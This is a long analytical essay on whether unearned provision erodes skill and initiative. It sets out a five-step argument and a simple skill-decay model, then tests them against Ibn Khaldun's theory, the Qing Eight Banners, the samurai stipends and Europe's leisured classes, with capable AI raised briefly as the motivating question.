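# Skill and initiative when needs are met without effort: aristocracies, oil states, welfare and capable AI

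## The claim that effortless provision weakens people, and how to test it

Effortless provision is a reliable supply of what people need that does not depend on their own work. A family that lives on rents from its land has it, and so does a citizen whose government shares out oil revenue. People have long claimed that living this way weakens people over time, so that they lose skills and the readiness to start anything difficult, and cannot fend for themselves if the supply stops. Artificial intelligence (AI) renews interest in the claim, because systems that could do most useful work, and do it for people's good, might extend effortless provision from small classes and a few states to whole populations.

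The usual evidence for this claim comes from heirs, relief recipients and citizens of oil states. In his 1889 essay *Wealth*, the steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie considered what large bequests usually did to heirs and concluded, "I would as soon leave my son a curse as the almighty dollar." He granted that some millionaires' sons were unspoiled and did great public service, but he thought them rare. Roosevelt (1935), the president who had expanded federal relief, gave a similar warning about its recipients in his *Annual Message to the Congress*.

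The version of the claim about citizens of oil states describes a mechanism in the most detail. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987) described states that live mainly on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, and hardly tax their own citizens. By his figures, 2 to 3 percent of the labour force in the Arab oil states of his day produced and distributed the oil wealth, and nearly everyone else lived by passing it on or spending it. He thought this produced a "rentier mentality", which he defined as "a break in the work-reward causation", meaning that people come to see income as a matter of luck or position, unconnected with work or risk. The idea was still in use in May 2026, when the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, defined rent as income that comes from outside the country, takes little work to generate and goes mainly to the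 government.

Heirs and families on relief have little in common except that both receive income more or less regardless of whether they work. An heir who takes a job keeps his inheritance, while a family on relief usually loses some benefit when it earns. Many citizens of oil states receive their share of the wealth as a government salary, and Beblawi remarked that civil servants there usually saw their main duty as being present in the office. Each of these arrangements could produce idleness for a different reason.

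### The five-step argument

The claim is longer than it looks. To get from a steady income to a helpless population, all of the following have to happen:

1. Provision lowers effort. People who no longer need to work do less of it.
2. No other demanding activity takes the place of the work.
3. Skill goes. Adults forget what they do not practise, and the young never learn what they have no reason to learn.
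4. The loss passes to children and institutions. Parents cannot teach what they do not know, and schools and offices stop expecting it.
5. People do not recover the skill when provision fails.

Later sections test different steps of this five-step argument. Lottery prizes and basic income trials mainly test whether effort falls, Europe's leisured classes show what people do with free time, and long unemployment shows whether skill survives disuse. The argument fails if any step fails, but the implications depend on which one. If people with a secure income go on working much as before, the argument goes no further. If they work less but take up something just as hard, they end up with different skills, which may or may not be the ones they would need if the money ran out. If only the last step fails, the loss is real but temporary. If each step had an 80% chance of being true and the steps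 were independent, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of being true.

### Terms

Competence means the skills that a person or group can actually exercise, as distinct from credentials or income. An engineer who can no longer design a bridge still has the degree but has lost the competence. (Older writers, Carnegie among them, also used "competence" for a modest fortune, enough to live on, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here.) Initiative is the readiness to start demanding activity that nobody compels, and to persist in it, as when a pensioner founds a choir and keeps it going through a bad winter. A person can have either without the other, like a skilled clerk who never begins anything unasked or an enterprising heir who starts ten ventures without the skill to run one.

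Unearned income is income that does not depend on the recipient's current work, such as a lottery prize paid in yearly instalments. It can reduce work through the income effect, which is the change in how much people work when they become richer but the reward for an extra hour stays the same. A nurse who inherits a house and drops one shift a week shows an income effect. The substitution effect is the change in work caused by a change in that reward. If a cleaner loses 60 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns, an extra dollar of wages is worth 40 cents to her, and she may turn down the hours even though she is poor.

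Government economists also separate these two effects when they forecast what a law will do. *How CBO Estimated the Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act* (Bart, Falk and Mok, 2026), a working paper of the US Congressional Budget Office, distinguishes the resources available to people who are not working from what an additional hour of work pays after taxes and benefits. Only the income effect comes from provision itself. If the cleaner works less because of the 60 cents, a legislature could change that by altering the withdrawal rule, and her case is not evidence that security weakens anyone's will.

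Skill depreciation is the loss of a skill through disuse. For example, a translator who hasn't spoken Polish for ten years struggles to find words. Non-acquisition is the failure to learn a skill because there is little reason to, as when the translator's daughter never learns Polish because nobody at home needs it. Depreciation affects the generation that first receives the provision, while non-acquisition affects those born into it, so a study of one is poor evidence about the other.

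Selection is a difference that existed between groups before the provision began. If employers dismiss their least able workers first, the unemployed will look less skilled than the employed even if idleness has done them no harm. In *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2020) name this as one of the two main obstacles to measuring how skill decays; the other is that most workers' skill is hard to observe. They avoided both by studying teachers in Greece, where education graduates joined a waiting list for public teaching posts, ordered by the date on their degree. Small differences in that date depended on factors such as the timing of an oral examination or a slow office, so similar teachers waited for different lengths of time. The researchers measured how well the teachers then taught by their pupils' examination scores.

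Studies of unearned income face the same difficulty, since people who come into money usually differ from people who do not. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, a clean test requires a change in income that is as good as random and that falls on particular individuals, so that prices and preferences stay fixed. A lottery draw comes close to meeting these conditions, but aristocracies and oil states do not. In oil states, the money reached everyone at once and changed prices, wages and government.

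### A simple model of skill

Arithmetic helps to show which of the five steps carries the most weight. Suppose that next year's skill consists of what survives of this year's skill plus whatever this year's effort adds:

next year's skill = (1 − d) × this year's skill + k × effort

Here d is the share of skill that decays in a year and k is the skill that one unit of effort yields. Someone who makes the same effort every year ends up at a level where the gain just replaces the loss. At that level d × skill equals k × effort, so:

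steady skill = k × effort / d

Take 5 percent a year as an illustrative value of d, close to the 4.3 percent that Dinerstein and colleagues estimate for inexperienced Greek teachers. If effort stops altogether, each year leaves 95 percent of the skill of the year before, and skill halves in about 13.5 years (the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of 0.95). If effort falls by 5 percent and stays there, steady skill falls by only 5 percent, and it takes 13.5 years to cover half of even that distance. Starting from a steady level of 100, the model gives these figures:

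| Lasting cut in effort | Skill after 10 years | Skill after 30 years | Skill in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 50 percent | 80 | 61 | 50 |
| 100 percent | 60 | 21 | 0 |

The proportion of skill people eventually lose therefore depends on how much they reduce their effort, while the decay rate d affects only how quickly they lose it. If d is 20 percent a year, unused skill halves in about three years, but a 5 percent cut in effort still lowers skill by only 5 percent. Evidence that unused skills fade quickly therefore doesn't prove that provision weakens people, unless provision also makes them stop using those skills.

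How much people reduce their effort depends on how large the provision is. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, found that an extra dollar of unearned income lowers a household's labour earnings by about 50 cents. At that rate, a yearly payment of $6,000 to a household that earns $60,000 would cut its earnings by $3,000, or 5 percent, as in the top row of the table. A payment as large as the household's earnings would halve them, if the ratio held that far. Earnings are also an imperfect stand-in for effort, which in the model includes anything that exercises the skill, paid or unpaid.

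Because the model uses an average, a cut of 5 percent could mean that everyone eases off slightly or that one person in twenty gives up entirely. Average skill is the same in both cases, but in the second a small group loses the skill completely while the rest keep all of it and could teach it.

It also holds k fixed, but the fourth step of the argument is in effect that k falls when the previous generation has less to teach. If k shrinks in strict proportion to the parents' skill, and effort stays 5 percent below its old level for good, the loss of skill is 5 percent in the first generation, about 10 percent by the second and 23 percent by the fifth. A small drop in effort is harmless only if teaching holds up, or if someone notices the decline and works harder.

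Economists have long treated skill as a stock that learning builds and time wears away. An early formal version is Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, where people choose how much to learn by comparing the cost of learning with what the skill will earn. The value today of one more unit of skill is:

value = a / (r + d) × [1 − e^(−(r + d) × years left)]

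In this formula, a is what the unit earns in a year, r is the interest rate, and "years left" is the number of years until retirement. With r and d both at 5 percent, a person with ten working years left values the unit about a third less than a person with forty. Economists' argument for non-acquisition is therefore that a young person who expects to work only briefly has much less reason to train.

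Two features of Ben-Porath's analysis limit how far it supports the larger claim. When learning requires only the learner's own time, a general fall in pay leaves the amount of learning unchanged, because it reduces both the later reward for study and the pay given up to study. He also assumed away leisure and any liking for skill for its own sake, but the first step of the five-step argument is largely about leisure, and a liking for skill could defeat the second.

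### Three confounders

Selection is mainly a problem for statisticians. The historical cases have three other problems, each of which can make abundance appear to have caused harm when it did not.

Rules that forbid other work are the easiest to overlook. The Greek teachers are a small modern example. They would have lost their claim to a teaching post if they had taken a full-time job elsewhere, so their years on the list don't show that they preferred idleness. Rules can also let people profit from work they don't do. Beblawi described how oil states reserved most trades and professions for nationals. A citizen could then act as a sponsor (*kafil*), lending his name to a foreigner who did the work and taking a share of the proceeds. The licensing law may explain the sponsor's idleness as much as the oil does. In such cases, it helps to ask what would have happened to a member of the group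 who took an ordinary job.

Another mistake is to treat impoverished heirs as examples of effortless provision. In the essay reprinted by Saylor Academy, Carnegie used Europe's landed families, who left their estates to the eldest son, as a warning against inherited fortunes because the successors had become impoverished. But an impoverished heir no longer has his needs met without effort. Idleness may have ruined him, or his rents may have fallen first and left him without the means to train for other work. In the second case, his failure is evidence about the effects of poverty. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how much the family actually received, whether it arrived on time, and whether skill began to decline before or after income did.

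Some of the sources also moralise. Beblawi traced the long hostility to unearned income to religious ethics and a later faith in salvation through work, and said economists had adopted it. He called the idle rentier a caricature, but he sometimes moralised himself, as when he wrote of the "original sin" of royal favour behind the Gulf states' public services. Carnegie was arguing that fortunes should not go to families, so he had reason to emphasise spoiled heirs. Roosevelt's warning is harder to discount because his own government supplied what he was warning against.

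A disapproving witness may be right, but researchers need to separate what he saw from what he inferred, and give more weight to records kept for other purposes, such as payrolls and examination results. Without such records, a plausible idea can go untested for a long time. In *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, Hertog (2020) found that the concept of a rentier mentality had been central to writing on oil states since the 1980s, but that scholars had hardly tested it.

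## Ibn Khaldun's theory of decline and the stipended warriors of China and Japan

Six centuries before Beblawi wrote about oil states, the North African historian Ibn Khaldun made a similar argument about dynasties. In *The Muqaddimah*, the introduction to his universal history, written in 1377, he wanted to explain why hardy desert peoples kept conquering rich cities and then losing them to the next hardy people. He started from the view that people's character comes mostly from the habits their way of life requires, and little from inborn temperament.

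### Ibn Khaldun's cycle

In Ibn Khaldun's account, desert nomads have no walls or garrison to protect them. They carry weapons, sleep in snatches and listen for every distant bark, and over time courage becomes second nature. They also depend on one another. A man without kin slips away when fighting starts because he fears that nobody will support him. Only close-knit groups therefore survive. He calls this loyalty *asabiyya*, usually translated as "group feeling". It grows out of kinship, but clients and allies who live closely with the group can come to share it.

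In Ibn Khaldun's theory, tribes win power through group feeling. A tribe with more of it subdues a tribe with less and absorbs its strength, until it is a match for the ruling dynasty and takes over when that dynasty weakens. Power brings wealth, and wealth removes the conditions that made the tribe courageous. People who live in comfort leave their defence to a militia and city walls, and stop carrying arms. Their children think it beneath them to look after themselves. Townspeople travelling with nomads can't find the road or the watering places on their own.

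Ibn Khaldun thought that rich people still put up tall buildings, refine their cooking and perfect their crafts. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics, in its summary of his theory, describes an expanding dynasty as channelling labour and resources into crafts, arts and sciences. He therefore had an answer to the objection that people will replace the old demanding activities with new ones. They may well do so, but skills such as fine cooking do not help them defend a city.

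Ibn Khaldun's best-known claim is that a family's prestige lasts about four generations. The founder knows the work it took to gain his position. His son learns the necessary qualities from him, but less well than he would have by practice. The grandson imitates what he has heard they did. The great-grandson believes that people obey him because of his birth and treats them with contempt, so they transfer their loyalty to another branch of the family. In this theory, the qualities are lost because each heir learns from a poorer source than his father did, not because anyone forgets what he learned.

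Ibn Khaldun also described a recovery. The Israelites who left Egypt were too timid to fight for the land that Moses promised them, so God kept them in the desert for forty years, until a new generation had grown up there. A people can therefore regain its strength, even if the weakened generation never does. But oppression in Egypt, not luxury, had weakened the Israelites. Ibn Khaldun thought harsh rule, punishment and humiliating taxes destroyed courage as surely as comfort did. Anyone who uses his theory to explain a helpless population therefore has to ask whether oppression or comfort made it so.

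The theory is hard to refute. Ibn Khaldun allowed that a house might fall in fewer than four generations or last into a fifth or sixth, and if we judge a group's solidarity by whether it wins, the losers will always seem to have lacked it. A fair test needs evidence of skill and solidarity that doesn't depend on whether the group won or fell. The theory would be in doubt if a conquering group lived securely on other people's work for more than six generations and kept its fighting skill and solidarity. It would also be in doubt if groups that had to support themselves declined just as fast, or if skill fell only after the provision had failed.

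### The Eight Banners

The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912, closely resemble Ibn Khaldun's conquering tribe. Before the conquest, their leader Nurhaci had organised them into the Eight Banners, divisions that included whole households as well as fighting men. Most of these households then supported themselves. *Tributary Labour Relations in China During the Ming-Qing Transition* (Moll-Murata, 2016) describes their core as farmers, hunters and gatherers who received grain from the ruler only when they were on campaign. After 1644 the court stationed them in Beijing and in garrisons across the country and paid them permanent stipends. It also gave them land for their dependants to farm, but they generally sold it.

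Banner status was hereditary. According to *Manchus and Han*, by the historian Edward Rhoads (2000), every banner person belonged to a company, whose captain submitted a register every three years with each member's name, age, occupation and family ties. The register showed who was eligible to replace a soldier who had died or retired. Pay came in silver, counted in taels (a tael was a little over an ounce), and in rice, counted in piculs (a picul was roughly what one man could carry). Zheng (2025), in *Parties and Scandals*, gives these yearly rates:

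| Recipient | Silver (taels) | Rice (piculs) |
|---|---|---|
| First-rank prince | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Lowest titled noble of the imperial clan | 110 | 55 |
| Cavalryman in Beijing | 36 | about 23 |
| Foot soldier in Beijing | 18 | about 11 |
| "Idle" bannerman with casual palace work | 1 to 2 | no regular ration |

In 1808 the Jiaqing Emperor reminded the bannermen that he had given them food they did not have to grow and clothes they did not have to weave. He urged them to keep up their riding, archery and Manchu, and to give up drink, gambling, extravagance and prostitutes. His tone was mild. He thought only a few individuals had fallen short of their ancestors, and he expected the old customs to return. Ibn Khaldun put the shortest length of a generation at forty years. By that measure the fourth generation after the conquest ended in 1804, so the emperor's worries came at roughly the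 time Ibn Khaldun's theory predicts decline.

The evidence for a real decline varies by skill. For riding and archery, it consists largely of complaints. In 1799 the same emperor recalled attending a review of the Hangzhou garrison with his father in 1784, where arrows missed and riders fell off their horses. One ruler's memory of one review is weak evidence, and repeated orders to practise are not much better, since they show only that the court believed practice was slipping.

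The decline of Manchu is easier to establish. Rhoads reports that by the end of the dynasty, bannermen in the southern city of Guangzhou spoke the Mandarin Chinese of the north, where their ancestors had been stationed, and usually avoided the local Cantonese, although they understood it. They had lost Manchu but had kept Mandarin for more than two centuries, probably because everyone in the garrison used it every day. Manchu survived longest in offices, where people's jobs depended on it. At the Board of Revenue, 141 scribes, almost half of the ministry's statutory officials, were there mainly to translate documents from Chinese into Manchu.

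The military record does not fit Ibn Khaldun's timetable well. *Qing Military Institutions and Their Effects on Government, Economy, and Society, 1640–1800* (Dai, 2017) describes the banners as the main and elite force in the dynasty's frontier wars. These wars went on for a century and a half after the conquest, or about six generations of 25 years. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghar empire, a Mongol power in Central Asia, and in the early 1790s they invaded Nepal by way of Tibet. A larger army of Chinese troops fought beside the bannermen, and a commander of those troops did most to win a war in the 1720s. Some of the later campaigns were disasters. But the banners were still fighting far from home when, by the four-generation rule, they should have been useless.

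Later defeats are harder to interpret. Porter, in *Zhao Quan Adds a Salary*, notes that a banner soldier around 1800 was unlikely to see much fighting, so his training went largely untested. In 1900 foreign troops marched on Beijing to relieve their besieged legations and shattered three partly modernised banner armies on the way. Rhoads calls the defence valiant but futile. Ibn Khaldun predicted that comfort would destroy courage, but these men did not lack it. The defeat is also weak evidence about the traditional skills, because even the best mounted archers would have lost to riflemen and artillery.

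### The livelihood problem

Nineteenth-century officials debated the "Eight Banners livelihood" problem, and the court increasingly blamed it on the bannermen's morals. Scandals encouraged this view. In 1838 an inspector interrupted a Buddhist abbess's birthday party outside Beijing, where princes and officials were smoking opium with prostitutes. The next year the authorities caught imperial clansmen gambling on cricket fights and singing on a public stage.

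Zheng argues that the court mistook the habits of a small, rich minority for a general trend. Common soldiers, clerks and men without posts couldn't afford such parties, and many despised those who could. Bannermen wrote ballads that mocked the guests at the convent. Yigeng, a disgraced prince's brother who had lost his own noble status, wrote one of the first private accounts of the affair. He called himself the world's number one good-for-nothing, but he wrote more than a dozen ballads in a genre that bannermen had created. His career fits poorly with the second step of the five-step argument, which requires that nothing demanding takes the place of work.

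The provision was neither generous nor secure for most bannermen. The court had fixed the pay scale at the start of the dynasty and did not adjust it as prices rose. It also kept the number of soldiers roughly constant while the banner population multiplied. According to Moll-Murata, each salaried man had between five and ten dependants, including bondservants and slaves. If a Beijing cavalryman had ten and was the household's only earner, his pay came to about 3 taels and 2 piculs a head. Many families lived on credit.

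Much of the bannermen's apparent idleness came from a shortage of posts. The word for an "idle" bannerman, *sula*, meant one without a salary. In three Beijing companies in 1904, between 38 and 53 percent of the adult men had no salaried post, by Rhoads's count. In family records from the northeast, the share was around 90 percent. In one generation of the Guan family there, living in the early nineteenth century, three of the 87 males became soldiers.

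These men also could not easily take other work. The rules allowed bannermen to be soldiers, officials or farmers and barred them from trade and other occupations. A man who went more than about 13 miles from Beijing without permission counted as a deserter, and in most provinces the limit was half that. A bannerman who did not open a shop may have lacked initiative, but the law would have stopped him anyway. The Greek teachers illustrate the same confounder on a small scale. Ibn Khaldun himself held that people who live under close control lose their self-reliance for reasons unrelated to luxury.

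Many bannermen did other work where it was legal. *Ethnic Boundaries and Identity Fluidity of Bannermen and Civilians* describes large numbers around Beijing who lived by farming. The court had less success turning city bannermen into farmers. During a fiscal crisis in the early nineteenth century, it sent families from the capital to Shuangcheng in the far northeast, starting with 53 households, as Shuang Chen recounts in *State-Sponsored Inequality*. Moll-Murata judges that resettlement campaigns in general achieved little. Perhaps the families had never learned to farm, which would be non-acquisition. But they had also left the empire's largest city for a frontier weeks away, and even skilled farmers might have wanted to go home.

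Porter's account of a fraud in Guangzhou shows what a stipend was worth to people who had lost it. From the 1750s the court expelled many Chinese families from the provincial banners to reserve those banners for Manchus. Zhao Quan, whose father had been expelled, had a son in 1793 and arranged for a Manchu bannerman to secretly adopt the boy and register him as his own. The two men planned to live in old age partly on the boy's future pay. In 1813 the son became a cavalryman, the adoptive father refused to share the pay, and the scheme came out. Zhao told his interrogators that the expulsion had left him with no means of support. He had good reason to plead poverty, and they probably tortured him, so we can't tell from his statement whether life in the banners had left his family unable to earn.

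In an edict of 1865 the court allowed bannermen to leave the garrisons and earn their own living, and in 1898 it lifted the ban on outside employment, but officials carried out neither measure. In 1901 two governors-general, Zhang Zhidong and Liu Kunyi, proposed to leave the posts of departing soldiers empty and spend the savings on schools. Bannermen would draw their stipends while they learned a trade and lose them once they could support themselves. Rhoads records that the two men expected this to solve most of the problem within five or ten years. The proposal would have tested directly whether the bannermen could recover lost skills, but the empress dowager Cixi responded with smaller changes, such as allowing Manchus to marry members of the Han majority.

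### Office and examinations

Some of the richest bannermen became highly accomplished, although on a simple reading of the theory they should have declined furthest because their provision was the most secure. The Wanggiya clan hired prominent scholars as private tutors for its sons and built them a large library. According to Zheng, its members passed the imperial examinations and reached high office in nearly every generation. These examinations were long and competitive, and passing them took years of study that a rich young man could have avoided.

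The Wanggiya are remembered because they succeeded, so their case does not prove that wealth is harmless. A family of the same clan name in the northeast left records of 123 males over four generations, and only 12 of them ever held a post. The difference between the two branches was probably money for tutors and access to office. If so, the poorer branch held few posts because it had too little provision.

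Bannermen also competed on easier terms. Rhoads finds that they took 5.4 percent of the highest examination degrees between 1862 and 1894, helped by separate quotas, although they made up about 1 percent of the population. They could also sit a shorter examination in translation, which was closed to Han candidates. In the early nineteenth century, about one in fifteen passed it at the provincial level. Others bought a post or gained one through a father's record of service. Over the dynasty, 72 percent of Han governors-general held one of the two higher degrees, compared with 34 percent of those from the Manchu banners.

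This gap is some of the clearest evidence in the Chinese case for the argument's fourth step, in which institutions stop expecting a skill. The court had lowered the requirements of office for a privileged group, and members of that group were less likely to earn the degree that everyone else needed, though a governor-general without one may still have governed well. The stipend itself need not have caused this, because a bannerman with the same income but no reserved posts would have had as much reason to study as his Han neighbour.

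### The samurai and the end of their stipends

Japan's samurai also lived on hereditary stipends, and they went without war for much longer. Their last large campaign before the nineteenth century was against a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38. For more than two centuries afterwards, the shogun (Japan's military ruler) and some 260 regional lords kept paying their warriors, mostly in rice. Samurai families made up 5 or 6 percent of the population and lived mainly in castle towns, away from the land. Their stipends were unreliable too. Lords short of money "borrowed" back part of them, in bad years as much as half, and poor samurai made umbrellas or lanterns at home.

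But the lords put many samurai to work collecting taxes, keeping accounts, managing rivers and settling disputes. Ronald Dore, in *Education in Tokugawa Japan* (1965), traced the schools that the lords set up for samurai sons, where boys studied the Chinese classics as well as the military arts. By the 1860s more than 200 domains had such a school, and nearly all samurai men could read and write. In this respect they were more skilled than the founders of their houses, many of whom had been rough soldiers. The spread of learning is more surprising because appointments still depended heavily on family rank. People had come to expect a samurai to be educated, whether or not it won him promotion.

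In 1868 lower-ranking samurai, mainly from the outlying domains of Satsuma and Choshu, overthrew the shogun and formed a new government under the Meiji Emperor. This partly fits Ibn Khaldun's theory that power passes to a branch of the same people that has stayed away from the luxury of the court. But these samurai and their forebears had also lived on stipends, through two and a half centuries of nearly unbroken peace, and they could still organise and win a civil war.

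The new government then abolished the samurai's stipends, which took up between a quarter and a third of its spending, a step the Qing court kept postponing with its own warriors. It opened farming and trade to samurai in 1871, offered to buy out their stipends in 1873, and in 1876 made those who still had stipends exchange them for government bonds. Most lower samurai earned less in interest than a labourer earned in wages. The government also introduced conscription and forbade samurai to wear swords in public, so within a few years they lost their income, their profession and the badge of their rank.

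This tests the last step of the five-step argument, and the results varied widely. Many former samurai became teachers, policemen, army officers or officials. Others invested their bonds in shops and workshops that failed, and "samurai business methods" came to mean incompetence. The government lent former samurai money to start farming and manufacturing, often without success. In 1877 the samurai of Satsuma rebelled, and an army made up largely of conscripted commoners, with a few years of modern training and better supplies, defeated them.

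Historians disagree about how far former samurai led Japan's industrial growth. Johannes Hirschmeier, in *The Origins of Entrepreneurship in Meiji Japan* (1964), gave much of the credit to a samurai ethic of public service that made men willing to take risks for the nation. Kozo Yamamura replied in *A Study of Samurai Income and Entrepreneurship* (1974) that writers had exaggerated the samurai's role and that merchants and wealthy farmers, who cared about profit, were responsible for much of the growth. Samurai status is also a poor guide to upbringing, and neither Iwasaki Yataro nor Shibusawa Eiichi is good evidence about the effects of living on a stipend for generations. Iwasaki, who founded Mitsubishi, came from a rural family that had sold its samurai rank. Shibusawa, who helped to start hundreds of companies, was a prosperous farmer's son who became a samurai in his twenties.

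I find Yamamura's side more persuasive on business. The facts are clearer in government, where former samurai held most of the senior posts for decades. But they had won the war and appointed their friends, so their dominance is weak evidence about the average samurai. It does show that a stipended class could supply enough capable administrators to run a modernising state.

### Why the outcomes differed

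Neither case can show that provision lowers effort, because both governments restricted other work. Both support a narrower version of the third step, in which people lose the particular skills they no longer need. Spoken Manchu is the best example. The second step does not hold for the Wanggiya, Yigeng or the samurai who became administrators, all of whom took up something demanding in place of war.

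The two countries most likely differed because of the kind of work available. Samurai made up nearly the whole government of their domains, so an ordinary samurai had a fair chance of a post that required writing and arithmetic. In China, Han graduates filled much of the local administration. Bannermen had reserved posts, many in the capital and some with low entry requirements, but most bannermen had no post. If this explanation is right, whether warriors kept their skills depended more on having a job that had to be done properly than on receiving a stipend.

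The stipends also ended differently in the two countries. The Japanese government opened other occupations to samurai before it ended their stipends, gave them some capital, and was creating schools, an army and a police force that needed literate recruits. In China, bannermen stayed on the registers until the revolution of 1911–12. The republic promised to keep paying them, but the payments dwindled, and many in Beijing ended up pulling rickshaws. Their case is weak evidence that lost skill never returns, because they had not been given the training or openings that the samurai received.

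Part of the contrast may arise because historians of the samurai focus on ministers and company founders, while historians of the bannermen focus on debtors and opium smokers. Comparing samurai who failed as shopkeepers with Tieliang, a bannerman from a provincial garrison who rose to the Grand Council in 1905, would make China look more successful than Japan.

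## What Europe's leisured classes could and could not do, 1660–1930

Bannermen and samurai lived on stipends, but for most of their history the law kept them out of other work. Europe's landed and moneyed families had far more freedom and usually more money. Custom discouraged them from trade, but an Englishman with a private income could farm, sit in Parliament, command a regiment, study natural history or do nothing. His choices therefore bear directly on the second step of the five-step argument, that nothing demanding replaces work.

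The competence of Europe's leisured classes depended on the skill. A landowner in 1850 might be unable to boil an egg but run his county capably as a magistrate and know more about beetles than anyone else in the country. The evidence differs for looking after oneself, governing and commanding, and freely chosen pursuits.

### Servants and self-care

The best-known argument that being served makes people dependent comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), two people each want the other to acknowledge him as a free and independent being. They fight, and each risks his life to show that he values something above survival. If one dies, the survivor has nobody left to acknowledge him. In the outcome that interests Hegel, one of them gives in for fear of death and becomes the other's bondsman. (Hegel's word, *Knecht*, means a servant or footman,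 according to *The roots of Hegel's "master-slave relationship"* (2007).)

From then on, the bondsman works on things that resist him, while the lord only enjoys the results. The lord fought for the assurance of being acknowledged by an independent person, but he has made the bondsman dependent, so the bondsman's acknowledgement cannot give him that assurance. The bondsman must hold back his desires while he works, and he sees his effort last in the thing he has shaped. In this way he discovers that he has a "mind of his own".

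In Hegel's account, the lord depends on the bondsman for acknowledgement and enjoyment, but Hegel does not describe the lord losing any skills. He also thought that a worker who had never felt absolute fear would gain only a limited cleverness from his work. The popular reading, in which the servant goes on to overthrow the master, owes much to the French philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in the 1930s. *How Not to Read Hegel* (2019), a post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, points out that the passage leads instead to Stoicism, a freedom that exists only in a person's own mind.

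Hegel had seen such households himself as a tutor to a patrician family in Bern. In *Who Thinks Abstractly?*, a short essay probably from 1807 or 1808, he praised French masters for treating their servants as friends. The master he describes takes snuff and checks the time while his servant does everything else, but Hegel took this scene from a novel by Diderot.

The popular view of the leisured classes as helpless is partly right about practical skills. Isabella Beeton's *Book of Household Management* (1861) advised a family with £1,000 a year to keep a cook, two housemaids, a nursemaid and a manservant. Beeton compared the mistress of a house to the commander of an army. To run such a household well, a woman had to keep accounts and judge character, but she might never cook a meal. Clementine Churchill told her husband's doctor that Winston had never been on a bus and had used the London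 Underground only once, during the General Strike of 1926, when he went round and round without knowing where to get off. He was Chancellor of the Exchequer at the time, and never having learned to use public transport had little effect on his career.

A gap of this kind matters more if people cannot fill it when the servants leave. The French Revolution provides a test, because it drove thousands of nobles abroad without their estates. The writer Chateaubriand nearly starved in London before he found work translating and teaching French. According to the gastronome Brillat-Savarin, an exile called d'Albignac made a small fortune there by dressing salads from house to house. Brillat-Savarin, also an exile, had taught French and played the violin in a New York theatre. Many exiles lived on British government relief instead, and those who coped are more likely to appear in memoirs. Still, these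 men earned a living from things they had learned for pleasure. They could also buy from or learn from the people around them, who had never stopped cooking, sewing and trading.

### Patronage in the civil service

Governing takes longer to learn than cooking. Until the 1850s, British ministers filled most civil service posts by patronage, often as a favour to a relative or political ally. In 1854 two officials, Sir Stafford Northcote and Sir Charles Trevelyan, proposed competitive examinations instead. They wrote that the service appealed to "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable", who could succeed there by avoiding any flagrant misdeed (Willis 2019). They also thought that parents sought these posts for sickly sons because the work was light and came with a pension.

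Their main charge was that a secure salary attracted idle people, but they offered little evidence for it. Hansard records a long attack on the report in Parliament by Lord Monteagle, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer, in March 1854. He complained that after more than five years of inquiry, the two men cited no practical witness and relied on a letter from an Oxford tutor. The papers before Parliament covered only eleven offices. He added that sickly young men could hardly be seeking an early pension, since nobody could draw one before ten years of service.

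Monteagle described officials who had ruined their health through overwork, but he named only a few, from a service that the report put at 16,000 people. He also held a well-paid Exchequer post himself. The novelist Anthony Trollope, a Post Office official, wrote in *The Civil Service as a Profession* that the charge had "no shadow of a pretext", and that lack of money at home had much to do with why young men joined. If he was right, many of them were not from the leisured class. But The Spectator wrote that same month that everybody acquainted with public business knew the service had defects. None of these witnesses had measured the clerks' work.

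Britain's civil service reformers did not think the upper classes were incapable. In January 1854 William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told his colleague Lord John Russell that open competition would give the higher classes a command over senior posts "which up to this time they have never enjoyed". Ellis quotes this letter in *Efficiency and Counter-Revolution* and shows that the proposed examination strongly favoured Oxford and Cambridge graduates. Gladstone evidently expected rich men's sons to study if a post depended on it. Examinations did not become the main way into the service until about 15 years later, according to the Civil Service's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015).

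Economists have since measured the effect of patronage in the British Empire, where it lasted much longer. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2017) studied 456 governors of 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 they were chosen by a single minister in London, the Secretary of State for the Colonies. Xu counted a governor as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, aristocratic rank or an elite school or university. Ministers changed about every three years, so a governor could gain or lose a connection without doing anything. The same governor in the same post raised 4 percent less revenue a year when he was connected, partly because he granted more exemptions from trade taxes. The gap disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments.

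The 4 percent reflects weaker incentives rather than lost ability, because a governor's ability does not fall when a friend becomes minister and recover when the friend leaves. It therefore supports the first step of the argument but not the third. Xu also found that patronage put less suitable men into posts, which is another selection effect. The study is weaker evidence about inherited wealth, because only about 9 percent of the governors were aristocrats. Revenue is also a narrow measure of how well a colony was governed, especially for the subjects who paid it.

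### Purchased commissions and naval families

Until 1871, most infantry and cavalry officers in the British army bought their commissions, up to the rank of lieutenant-colonel, which officially cost £4,500 in an ordinary infantry regiment. Critics pointed to Lord Cardigan, who had bought his way to command and led the disastrous Charge of the Light Brigade in 1854. But the Duke of Wellington had also bought promotions, and was a lieutenant-colonel at 24.

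The abolition of the purchase of officers' commissions in 1871 is a poor test of whether wealth had been producing bad officers. The war minister, Edward Cardwell, also shortened soldiers' terms of service and reorganised the regiments. Officers still came mostly from families with money, because pay in fashionable regiments stayed too low to live on. The British army's defeats in South Africa in December 1899 show that ending purchase was not enough to make the army effective.

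The navy provides better evidence. Nobody could buy a naval commission, as The Common Reader's *Nelson and the nepo-babies* notes, but family connections helped a boy from the day he joined. Horatio Nelson went to sea at 12 on his uncle's ship, according to VoxEU. Boys like him had to spend six years at sea and pass an examination by serving captains before they could become lieutenants.

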